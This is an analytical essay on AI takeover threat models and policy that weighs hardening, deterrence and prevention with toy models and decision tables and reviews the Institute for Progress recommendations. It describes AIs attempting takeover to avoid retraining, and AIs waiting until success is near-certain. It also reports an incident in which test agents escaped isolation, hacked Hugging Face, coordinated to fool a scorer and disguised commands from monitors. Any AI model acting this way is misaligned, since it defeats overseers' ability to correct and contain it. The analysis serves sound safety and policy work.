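The same unit of hardening achieves over fifty times as much in an even contest as it does against an AI six units ahead. So people can agree about what a measure does and still disagree about whether it's worthwhile, because some imagine a close contest and others imagine a superintelligence with a huge lead.

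Deterrence increases the benefit of hardening in close contests. People won't know the lowest chance of success at which an AI would attempt a takeover. If they consider every threshold from 0 to 100% equally likely, an AI with a chance p of success has a chance p of trying, so the overall chance of takeover is p². Halving p from 60% to 30% then cuts the chance of takeover by three-quarters, from 36% to 9%. Deterrence hardly helps against an AI six units ahead, because one more unit of hardening lowers the chance of takeover only from 99.5% to 98.7%.

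We can also use the curve to compare hardening with making the AI more content. An AI with threshold t attempts a takeover once its lead exceeds ln(t/(1 − t)), which is −1.4 for a threshold of 20% and 0.4 for a threshold of 60%. Making an AI content enough to raise its threshold from 20% to 60% therefore postpones its attempt as much as 1.8 units of hardening would.

Nobody has measured capability or hardening in these units, and the real curve could have a different shape. A reader of Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* objected that its diagrams treat capability as a single quantity, but accepted this for a toy model. The same simplification matters here because an AI could be six units ahead of people at persuasion and only level with them at making weapons. A city that hardened itself only against weapons would be better defended against them, but the AI would still win through persuasion.

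### Delaying an attempt

So far the AI's capability has stayed fixed, but AI companies keep making their systems more capable. Suppose capability rises by g units a year and hardening by h, and the AI is currently d units short of the lead at which it would try. It will get there after

d/(g − h) years.

If d = 3 and g = 3, the results are as follows.

| Hardening | Time until the AI tries |
|---|---|
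| None after today | 12 months |
| One extra unit today, then none | 16 months |
| One unit every year | 18 months |
| Two units every year | 36 months |
| Three units every year | Never |

A single round of hardening delays the attempt, but only hardening that keeps up with the AI can prevent it. The faster AI progresses, the shorter the delay. If capability rose by 12 units a year, one extra unit of hardening would delay the attempt by a month.

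In this model, an AI tries to take over as soon as its chance of success passes its threshold. If the threshold is 60%, it has a 60% chance of winning when it tries. Extra hardening that delays the attempt from 2028 to 2031 gives people three more years but doesn't improve their odds when it comes.

Delaying a takeover has some value even if nobody uses the extra time well. If the takeover would have killed everyone, a four-month delay gives humanity about 2.7 billion more years of life in total (8 billion people × 1/3 of a year). But the main hope is that people use the time to make the attempt less likely or prevent it entirely.

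The most promising time for this is Carlsmith's "sweet spot", when AI is useful for safety work but too weak to take over. Suppose an AI becomes useful for safety work at a capability of 4, and counts as too weak to take over while its chance of success is below 1%. On the logistic curve, this means its capability must be at least 4.6 units below society's hardening. If hardening is 10, the sweet spot runs from 4 to 5.4, and an AI gaining three units a year passes through it in under six months. Raising hardening to 11 extends this to almost ten months. If hardening is 8, there is no sweet spot, because any AI capable enough to help would already have a chance of success above 1%.

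During this period, AI could automate alignment research, test other systems for danger, forecast risks and help countries design agreements they can verify. Carlsmith considers the alignment research most important. If AI speeds up work on making AI more capable but people still do most safety research themselves, safety will fall behind.

Carlsmith also suggests that a pause in AI development is most valuable inside this range. A one-year pause before it would give people a year of their own work, while a one-year pause within it would also give them a year of work from very capable AI. If people could manage only one pause, this would be a strong reason to save it for later. But Carlsmith acknowledges that an early pause might make later ones easier, since governments would have practice and some of the necessary systems in place. Critics also have good reason to distrust a company that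 promises to race ahead and stop just before the danger point.

The delay could be wasted if AI becomes good at making stronger AI well before it becomes good at safety research, or if companies use its labour to build products. Hardening could even make it more difficult to restrain dangerous AI projects. Carlsmith notes that countries might use cyberattacks to sabotage each other's projects, which would be harder if every data centre were secure.

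Buterin thinks slowing down is valuable in its own right. He considers superintelligence in ten years less risky than in three, and less risky still in thirty. He favours a treaty on the most advanced computer hardware, and points out that many of the hardware security technologies needed for defence would also help verify the treaty.

Carlsmith says that once AIs are strong enough to take over, people are in a "spicy zone" where they rely on the AIs choosing not to. Hardening still affects how dangerous that zone is. For example, people are safer if a takeover would need ten different AIs to cooperate than if one AI could do it alone.

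### AIs that expect to lose anyway

Deterrence works badly on an AI that has little to lose. Companies often retrain and replace their models, so a misaligned AI might expect to lose its influence, or its goals, within months. In the earlier table, such an AI would attempt a takeover with only a 2% chance of success, which on the logistic curve means trying while almost four units behind.

In that case, defences have to defeat the attempt because they can't discourage it. The defences would usually succeed, and people would learn from a failed attempt that they had a misaligned AI. But the attempt could still kill many people, and the chance that one succeeds grows with the number of attempts. If fifty AIs each made an independent attempt with a 2% chance of success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. The danger would be lower if people reacted strongly to the first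 few attempts.

Hardening can also provoke an early attempt. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of success today and expects 80% next year, so it waits. If a government then announces a defence programme that would reduce next year's chance to 10%, the AI has a reason to act now. In 1914, some German generals similarly wanted war soon because they expected Russia's army to be far stronger by 1917.

People are still better off facing a takeover attempt with a 30% chance of success than a later one with an 80% chance. Announcing new defences therefore does harm only if the AI would otherwise have become less dangerous, for example because its developers were about to retrain it. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to harden early, before any AI has a realistic chance of exploiting the period between the announcement and the defences being in place.

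An incident in July 2026 showed that AIs can take harmful actions nobody approved long before they could overpower everyone. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot" and says the main cause was agents trying to cheat on their tasks.

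Two members of METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor for Redwood Research investigated separately and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), by one of the three investigators, describes 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that found a way to communicate. Of these, 700 worked together on the attack, and most of the attackers were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

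Trying to beat a test is very different from trying to take over the world, but this attack fits the idea that an AI with a poor alternative will take more risks. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the tasks they discussed during the attack, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. An agent stuck on one of those would fail if it followed the rules, so it had little to lose by breaking them. But OpenAI doesn't show that the agents reasoned this way, and it also blames training that had rewarded similar cheating.

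The agents wrongly believed that to succeed they had to get around a check, but the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack brought them no benefit. A defence that makes an attack pointless won't deter an AI that wrongly thinks it has something to gain.

Shutting down one copy may not deter the others either. Cotra reports that some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something useful. If an AI cares about what its copies achieve together, losing one of them matters little to it, so F is barely lower than N.

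People also have to notice an attempt before they can learn from it. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the attack on Hugging Face on 19 July, more than a week after it began. In about 7% of the records that Cotra's team studied, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. These seemed to be small and fairly obvious trials, but better ones would have been harder to find. After discovering the attack, OpenAI isolated the main model involved, delayed training and strengthened its safeguards.

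To Cotra, the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier. This impression is hard to test. Cotra is also unsure whether people will get another warning before it's too late. In the model, that depends partly on how quickly the AI's chance of success rises. An AI that will try at a 2% chance of success has to gain 6.8 more units before its chance reaches 95%. At three units a year, this takes more than two years, during which people might see several failed attempts. At twelve units a year, it takes less than seven months.

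### AIs that can afford to wait

The opposite worry is that an AI will behave well until it is almost sure to win. Suppose its chance of success is 70% now and will be 95% next year, with success worth 100 and failure worth 0. An attempt now is worth 70. If w is the chance that it will still be free to act next year, waiting is worth 95w, so it waits if w is above about 74%.

Regular retraining and better tests would lower w and push the AI to act sooner, when it is weaker. But they would also make not trying less attractive, which encourages desperate attempts. Rewards for cooperation have the opposite drawback, since an AI might collect them while its chances improved. Which risk is greater depends on how fast capabilities are rising. If they are rising quickly, defenders who would have a fair chance of stopping an attempt now may have no chance a year later.

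An AI that defences have deterred also looks like one that never wanted power. After several quiet years, leaders might decide that their AI is safe, cut spending on defence and give it more responsibility. That would lower H and raise the AI's chance of success, perhaps past its threshold. Deterrence therefore makes it more important to find out what the AI wants, because good behaviour is weak evidence of its goals.

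Readers of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* disagreed about how much an AI would value the peaceful alternative. One thought the value would be very close to zero, because the AI's goals would have almost nothing in common with ours. This reader also expected that steering an AI towards harmless-looking plans would produce plans that "look benign" but "tilt the playing field further in the AI's favor".

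Another reader thought violent takeover would usually be a bad choice for an AI, because war is wasteful and risky and other AIs might fight back. An AI that wanted paperclips could instead get rich by selling its labour and buy an enormous number of them. The reader added that as takeover becomes easier, its advantage over a compromise can also shrink, so even a small drawback might be enough to rule takeover out.

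This is a good reason to doubt that every misaligned AI would start a war, but it's less reassuring about whether people would keep control. A third reader replied that AIs could dominate people without breaking any law, for instance by spreading an ideology that persuaded them to go hungry so that the robot economy could grow. Defences against violence may encourage an AI to choose a lawful route instead. That could save many lives, but people might still have no say over their future.

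### When the AI is too far ahead to deter

If an AI is almost certain to succeed, it can ignore the consequences of failure. If it also has many routes to power, its dislike of certain methods matters less, because it can look for a route that avoids them. For example, an AI that objects to lying might find a way to mislead people that it doesn't count as lying. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for expecting takeover relies heavily on these two assumptions. If both hold, the AI needs only a slight preference for being in charge to attempt a takeover.

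Bostrom gives the extreme example of an AI whose only task is to make at least one paperclip. It takes over the world to check the paperclip again and make spares. Carlsmith replies that this plan would look much less attractive if there were even a 1% chance that people would respond by shutting the AI down and destroying the paperclip.

The threshold formula supports this. If the AI is already 99.9% sure that its paperclip exists, then N is 99.9, S is 100 and F is 0, so it needs a 99.9% chance of success. With a lead of seven units, its chance is 99.91%, so it would try. One more unit of hardening lowers the chance to 99.75%, which would deter it. So hardening can deter even an AI with an enormous lead if the AI is already nearly satisfied. An equally powerful AI with N = 20 would try either way.

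Closing some routes to takeover may also make it easier to train an AI not to try the rest. If every remaining route involves hacking data centres or lying to people, Carlsmith thinks even fairly crude training against such behaviour might be enough to stop an AI from trying. The same training would offer much weaker protection if hundreds of routes were open. However, this depends on people knowing which routes remain, and a superintelligence may find some they never considered.

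A lead of six or seven units is also not inevitable. Carlsmith points out that the first superintelligence won't arrive in today's world, because somewhat weaker AIs will already have spent time improving security and will still be around to monitor the new system. Competing companies may also be close behind, though Kokotajlo doubts that anyone trustworthy will be close enough. Buterin accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, so he argues that people should avoid a race for dominance and spread AI technology widely enough to keep a balance of power.

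## Which measures qualify when takeover futures are counted

A government planning its budget has to decide what to buy without knowing whether an AI will ever try to take over, or how much more capable than people it would be. The table below shows how that decision might go, using invented numbers. Each number is an option's net gain or loss compared with doing nothing.

| | Ordinary hazards | Misuse of AI | Contested takeover | Overwhelming takeover |
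|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching and backups | 2 | 6 | 1 | −1 |
| Disease surveillance | 1 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Centralised AI-run defence | 1 | 7 | −4 | −5 |
| Prevention at source | −1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patching and backups help most when criminals use AI to break into computers. They help only a little in a contested takeover, because the AI may find another way in. Disease surveillance helps more in that case, since an AI that is short of robots may depend on a pathogen, and an early warning could spoil its plan. In the future where the AI is overwhelming, both measures lose 1 unit, assuming the takeover comes before their benefits make up for the resources spent on them.

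Centralised AI-run defence uses a single AI system to watch a country's networks and laboratories and act without waiting for people. It reacts fastest, so it is the best option against human attackers. But a hostile AI could capture it, which would make a contested takeover more likely to succeed and an overwhelming one quicker or more violent.

Prevention at source wastes 1 unit if no one would have built a dangerous AI. It is worth 8 units in both takeover futures, including the overwhelming one, because it keeps the AI from being built.

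### How the choice changes

The strict test requires a net gain in every future considered. If the government considers only ordinary hazards and misuse, patching, surveillance and AI-run defence pass, but prevention fails because it loses a unit in the ordinary future. If the government also considers contested takeover, AI-run defence fails too. If it then adds overwhelming takeover, no option passes, because patching and surveillance each lose a unit there.

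Minimax regret always selects an option, the one whose worst regret is smallest. In the contested future, for example, surveillance gains 3 and prevention would have gained 8, so surveillance has a regret of 5. The next table gives each option's worst regret as the government considers more futures.

| | First two futures | First three | All four | All four, if prevention fails in the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
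| Patching and backups | 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Disease surveillance | 2 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Centralised AI-run defence | 1 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Prevention at source | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Doing nothing | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With two futures, patching and AI-run defence tie for the lowest worst regret. Surveillance wins with three, and prevention wins with four.

The right-hand column assumes that prevention also fails in the overwhelming future, perhaps because a secret project builds the AI anyway, so prevention loses 1 unit there instead of gaining 8. Surveillance is then the best choice again, as it was before the government considered that future. Considering an additional future can therefore change the choice if prevention could work there, but need not change it if nothing would work.

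When all four futures are counted, doing nothing has a lower worst regret than patching or surveillance, which fall one unit further short of prevention because they cost something. But a city health department can't stop anyone from building an AI. If we remove prevention from its options, patching and surveillance tie with a worst regret of 2, compared with 7 for doing nothing. So either measure can be a poor choice for a national government that has to pick one option, but a good choice for a city.

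### Adding probabilities

Suppose the government has two advisers. One thinks takeover is unlikely and gives the four futures probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%. The other is more worried and gives them 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%. To find an option's expected value, each adviser multiplies its result in each future by the probability of that future and adds up the answers. For patching, the first adviser gets

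0.6 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 2.75.

| | Adviser who thinks takeover unlikely | More worried adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Patching and backups | 2.75 | 1.6 |
| Disease surveillance | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Centralised AI-run defence | 1.7 | −1.1 |
| Prevention at source | 0.85 | 4.8 |

The advisers disagree about which option is best, but both expect patching and surveillance to be worthwhile, even though neither measure passes the strict test in all four futures. They disagree most about AI-run defence, which the first adviser would accept and the second would reject even if it were the only option.

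Prevention becomes the best choice once the total probability of the two takeover futures, t, is above one in three. This assumes that the two takeover futures are equally likely, as are the two milder ones. Patching gains 4 on average in the milder futures and nothing on average in the takeover futures, so its expected value is 4(1 − t). Prevention averages nothing in the milder futures and 8 in the takeover futures, so its expected value is 8t.

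### Measures that don't compete

The comparison so far assumed that the government could choose only one option. If it can afford several, each only has to be worth its own cost. The payoffs of patching and prevention add up to 1, 7, 9 and 7 in the four futures. The pair passes the strict test in all four, although neither measure does so alone.

Adding the scores gives only an approximate result. If prevention succeeds, patching is worth more than −1 because ordinary criminals remain, but surveillance is worth less than the 3 it scores in the contested future because there is no takeover to interrupt.

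A package of measures can also qualify as "no-regret" even if some of the measures in it don't. If the government adds AI-run defence to patching and prevention, the totals become 2, 14, 5 and 2. The package still passes the strict test, but adding AI-run defence has made the takeover futures worse by 4 and 5 units. Comparing the package with and without each measure shows which ones don't qualify.

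Two measures compete if they need the same scarce resource. Verification technology, one form of prevention, would let countries or companies check how others use their AI chips. By some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on it, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Some hardware security specialists hired to protect power stations might otherwise have worked on verification, whereas hiring laboratory staff to test sewage for viruses would take hardly anyone away from it.

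If patching replaces prevention, the government gains 3 and 5 units in the milder futures but loses 7 and 9 in the takeover futures. A hospital that buys backup disks from its own budget doesn't face this tradeoff, because it wouldn't otherwise have spent the money on an arms treaty.

The Institute for Progress also proposes a policy that would combine prevention and hardening. If AI companies' automated research became too dangerous, the government would encourage them to move staff and computing power from the riskiest work to other uses, including AI safety and society's resilience. A company might take engineers off dangerous research, which is prevention, and have them secure hospitals, which is hardening.

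### Leaving out futures in which nothing helps

A planner might want to ignore overwhelming takeover altogether, because a future that ends the same way whatever we do can't help us choose. The mathematics supports this. If p(s) is the probability of future s and V(a, s) is the value of option a there, the difference in expected value between options a and b is

Σ p(s) × [V(a, s) − V(b, s)].

If the two options do equally well in some future, the bracket is zero and that future doesn't affect the choice between them. For example, someone choosing between two roads to the airport can ignore the chance that the airline will cancel the flight. The chance still matters to someone deciding whether to go, or whether to pay for a faster road.

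Patching and surveillance both score −1 in the overwhelming future, so a government choosing between them can safely leave that future out. A government deciding whether to buy either one generally needs to include it, because the measure would still have a cost there. If overwhelming takeover had a probability of 80% and ordinary hazards 20%, patching would have an expected value of −0.4, but leaving out the takeover would make it look like a gain of 2. If the probability of takeover were 10% and ordinary hazards 90%, the expected value would be 1.7, so leaving out the takeover would make little difference.

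The omission does more damage when the options include prevention or AI-run defence. Suppose the more worried adviser leaves out the overwhelming future and scales up the other three probabilities so they total 100%.

| | With overwhelming takeover | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patching and backups | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Disease surveillance | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Centralised AI-run defence | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Prevention at source | 4.8 | 3.4 |

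Prevention's lead over surveillance shrinks from 3 units to less than half a unit, and AI-run defence changes from a loss to a gain. Some defences can make a future worse even if no defence can win in it.

Yudkowsky warned in 2022 against planning only for convenient worlds. Hopeful assumptions that may each look harmless can together leave a plan that fits very few futures. For example, a planner might assume that the AI won't be too far ahead, that defenders will have another AI they can trust, and that governments will notice the danger in time. If each assumption has a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the plan fits only 12.5% of futures, and prevention could have helped in many of the others.

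A defender of hardening might reply that a planner can focus on winnable futures without believing they are likely. That is right, as long as the planner keeps track of the probabilities and has checked every option, including prevention, before treating a future as lost.

The planner may also be wrong about which futures are lost. Suppose a fraction q of the futures that look overwhelming are really contested. Surveillance gains 3 in those and loses 1 in the others, so it is worth buying even for this group of futures if

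3q − (1 − q) > 0,

which means that q must be above 25%. For patching, which gains only 1 in a contested takeover, q must be above 50%. Giving unlikely or hopeless-looking futures a low weight is therefore safer than leaving them out.

### The Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about AI that does AI research by itself. They asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" this work. The Institute for Progress found some evidence that companies are getting close to automating their research, but considered it much less clear how far this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. Its report, published in August, makes 23 "low-regret" recommendations. The Institute says a policy should meet five criteria:

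- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the feared risks turn out to be unlikely.
- It doesn't systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It doesn't set up a regulator that people are likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

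The third criterion is the low-regret test, and the others mostly limit side effects. None of the five requires a policy to help, or even to do no harm, if an AI tries to take over, so a recommendation can meet them all and still score badly in the takeover columns. The table below adds a judgement about takeover futures.

| Area | Number of recommendations | Benefit if automated research proves harmless | Possible effect on takeover |
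|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Better public information about AI | Could expose a dangerous project |
| Government capacity | 3 | Officials who understand AI better | Could speed up the response to a warning |
| Risk management | 1 | Clearer safety standards | Could settle in advance when to slow down |
| Verification | 6 | Companies can prove they follow shared security rules | Could make limits on AI enforceable |
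| Resilience | 2 | Fewer successful cyberattacks and smaller epidemics | Helps if the takeover is contested |
| Lead over China | 7 | More electricity and computing power | Gains time, if the leader uses it for safety |
| International cooperation | 2 | Better contact between governments | Prepares for joint limits |

Only two of the 23 recommendations are mainly about hardening. Nine, on risk management, verification and international cooperation, prepare for prevention.

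In the invented table, prevention fails the low-regret test unless we allow a small loss. Research on verification can pass more easily, because it costs far less than stopping AI development and has other uses. But verification doesn't limit anything until governments agree on a limit. If the research costs 0.1 units and a working agreement is worth 8 units in a takeover future, the research's benefit in that future exceeds its cost if it raises the chance of an agreement by more than 1.25 percentage points.

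The seven recommendations on the lead over China are the hardest to score. They include tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making equipment, better protection against theft, and more electricity and data centres. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate that the United States is about eight months ahead and could extend its lead to more than two years. In the Race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee keeps using a suspect AI partly because a Chinese rival is two months behind, so a longer lead might have resulted in a safer decision. But more data centres can also speed up the development of dangerous AI, and nothing forces the leading country to use its extra time on safety.

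#### Cybersecurity

Recommendation 13 includes several cybersecurity projects. Operation Patchlight, a three-year national effort, would use leading AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source code. It would also give AI security tools and free computing power to the people who defend critical infrastructure. The Great Refactor would use AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of important code into Rust, a programming language designed to prevent common memory errors, and would secure the most important libraries before 2030.

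Both projects should pass the low-regret test, since ordinary criminals exploit the same flaws. They could also help somewhat in a contested takeover, because once people and independent tools have checked a rewritten program, it stays secure even if the AI that wrote it later proves untrustworthy.

Other proposals under the same recommendation are closer to the AI-run defence in the invented table. The Institute suggests AI that continuously hunts for intruders, and a shared system in which internet, cloud and financial companies track attacks on thousands of targets. These could be very effective against human hackers, but a hostile AI that took control of them would learn a lot about the defenders. The Institute partly addresses this danger by proposing an AI Security Office to look for "sleeper agents", AI models that act normally until a hidden trigger changes their behaviour.

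These projects also have to keep up with AI's cyber capabilities, which Fist and colleagues report are doubling roughly every five months. If that continued throughout Operation Patchlight's three years, those capabilities would double about seven times, a roughly 150-fold increase. Fist and colleagues also expected models as capable as Claude Mythos to be widely available to Chinese organisations by the end of 2026, about four months after the report came out. The systems whose loss would do the most harm should therefore be repaired first.

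#### Biosecurity

Recommendation 14 starts with keeping dangerous materials from attackers, for example by requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. For detection, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, would spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system that sequences all the genetic material in samples from travellers, wastewater and patients.

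That is about 24 cents a year for each American. If a severe pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year and would cost the country $5 trillion, the expected loss is $100 billion a year. The system would pay for itself if it reduced that loss by 0.08%. Both assumptions are rough, but even if the expected loss were ten times smaller, the system would still be worthwhile if it prevented 1% of that loss.

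The remaining measures would limit the damage from an outbreak. They include larger stockpiles of respirators, factories ready to make new treatments, and advance orders for antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. The government would also fund large trials of systems that clean the air with glycol vapours or far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light, and encourage building owners to install them. Running the trials first is sensible, because installing these systems is low-regret only if they work and are safe.

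Fist and colleagues argue that AI will help biological attackers more than defenders, because attackers mainly lack knowledge, which AI can supply, while defenders are short of factories and equipment. They acknowledge that AI's measured benefit to novices was not significant as of mid-2025. The low-regret case for biodefense doesn't depend on whether they are right, because natural epidemics already justify much of the work.

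#### Where the recommendations might get in each other's way

The recommendations compete in particular for the limited capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. Seven of the 23 headings include work for CAISI or more support for it. The Institute wants it to have 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. Without that expansion, work on cybersecurity could take people away from work on verification, so funding CAISI first would reduce the conflict.

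A subtler conflict comes from the Institute's remark that greater resilience could raise the threshold at which AI research needs pacing. This makes sense for misuse, because an AI's hacking ability is less of a reason to hold it back if hospitals can withstand AI-assisted hackers. But backups don't make an AI less likely to build a misaligned successor. If a government let risky research continue because its hospitals had backups, the backups would have displaced prevention, with the losses of 7 and 9 units in the takeover futures.

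Separate thresholds would avoid this. Fist and colleagues mention three possible ones: a cyber threshold based on breaking widely used encryption, a biological threshold based on how cheaply someone could make a weapon, and a misalignment threshold based on companies' tests or actual incidents. Better backups might justify relaxing the cyber threshold, but they wouldn't justify relaxing the misalignment threshold.

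One recommendation from the China group, that the government build a highly secure computing cluster, may do more against takeover than either of those labelled resilience. The cluster is mainly meant to stop foreign spies from stealing AI models, but developers could also test a new model there with less risk of it escaping. RAND estimates that a small version would cost $37 million to $50 million.

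### A case for resilience that doubts the takeover premise

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan support many of the same defences but doubt that a superintelligence will take over. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming independent agents. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) also makes resilience central to national AI strategy.

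Kapoor and Narayanan explained their position further in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that AI brings benefits and does harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, so society has many chances to intervene however fast the technology improves. They consider superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They also think that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that controlling it doesn't look especially hard.

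In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare resilience with nonproliferation, keeping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. A government trying to stop the spread would have to restrict more and more of what people publish and build. If a single technical advance then made powerful models cheap, a society that had relied on those restrictions would have little else to protect it.

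Kapoor and Narayanan point out that society has already adapted to superhuman tools for finding software flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. Fuzzers are freely available to attackers, but defenders can use them better because they have fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that AI could again give attackers the advantage for a time. They want schools, hospitals and power companies to get help testing their defences, as technology companies already do.

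This history is evidence that patching helps against human attackers. It is weaker evidence that patching would help against a takeover because, unlike a fuzzer, a misaligned superintelligence could choose targets and hide from the people using it.

Kapoor and Narayanan give most weight to the first two columns of the invented table, where patching and surveillance do well and prevention does badly. They wouldn't calculate expected values to weigh the other columns. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe lack a sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model. They class catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the question.

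Minimax regret uses no probabilities, yet it selects prevention when all four futures are counted, so rejecting probabilities doesn't by itself favour resilience. To get a different result, Kapoor and Narayanan have to leave out the takeover futures or give them very little weight, and either choice is a judgement about how likely those futures are.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to the category of speculative risk. Kapoor and Narayanan treat nuclear war as a non-speculative risk, but skilled forecasters have disagreed about its danger by a factor of ten. The paper also notes that in early 2020 some people dismissed the risk of a coronavirus pandemic because predicting one required unproven assumptions. It argues that being very uncertain about a danger doesn't justify acting as if we were certain of safety. This is a strong objection to leaving takeover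 out, but it doesn't establish how much weight takeover should get.

The claim that control is fairly easy also looks weaker after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI failed to contain models that were far from superintelligent. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that OpenAI's safeguards were poor.

AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, partly because it gives people time to find better solutions, but expects control to fail later. It compares the problem to computer security, where a good password stops most criminals but not a determined national intelligence agency. On this view, patching is worth doing, but prevention is still necessary.

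#### What restrictions cost if AI stays normal

Kapoor and Narayanan's worry about heavy restrictions implies that prevention should score far below −1 in the ordinary future. Restrictions could deprive people of useful tools and concentrate the AI market in a few companies. Their Knight essay gives the example of encryption, which the US government once tried to restrict for fear of helping criminals. The government eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

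With all four futures, prevention remains the minimax-regret choice until its loss in the ordinary future reaches 6 units. The thresholds differ for the two advisers, who use probabilities. The adviser who thinks takeover unlikely would consider prevention not worthwhile once the loss exceeded about 2.4 units. The more worried adviser would prefer prevention to every other single option until the loss reached 16 units. Evidence that restrictions cause large losses could therefore decide the question for the first adviser without changing the second's choice.

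The drawbacks of prevention also depend on the kind. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is much stronger against a worldwide halt, which would restrict every company at the frontier, than against research on verification, which restricts nobody.

Some resilience measures could help in milder futures but do harm in takeover futures. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that encouraging open-source AI could make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if it isn't. Stored respirators don't carry that risk, so it would be a mistake to judge all resilience measures together.

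#### Measures that both sides support

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They favour a broad range of defences, including alignment, and argue that resilience is the most neglected and must become central. This leaves room for some prevention, though they still expect the pace of change to depend more on people and institutions than on AI's capabilities.

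*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in 2025, sets out a good deal of agreement between the two sides. Both say that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned. They support independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, whether or not it led to superintelligence.

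People can support these measures without settling the dispute about takeover, but their support doesn't guarantee that anyone will carry the measures out. Resilience needs many agencies, companies and local services to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government has been bad at organising this. They suspect that restrictions on a few AI companies appeal to politicians partly because the president can impose them alone. A government could therefore pass over a measure that qualifies for a worse one that is easier to enact.

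Both sides also oppose giving current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, such as data centres, nuclear weapons or government decision-making. That would rule out the centralised AI-run defence in the invented table, even though it ties for best under minimax regret when the government considers only ordinary hazards and misuse.
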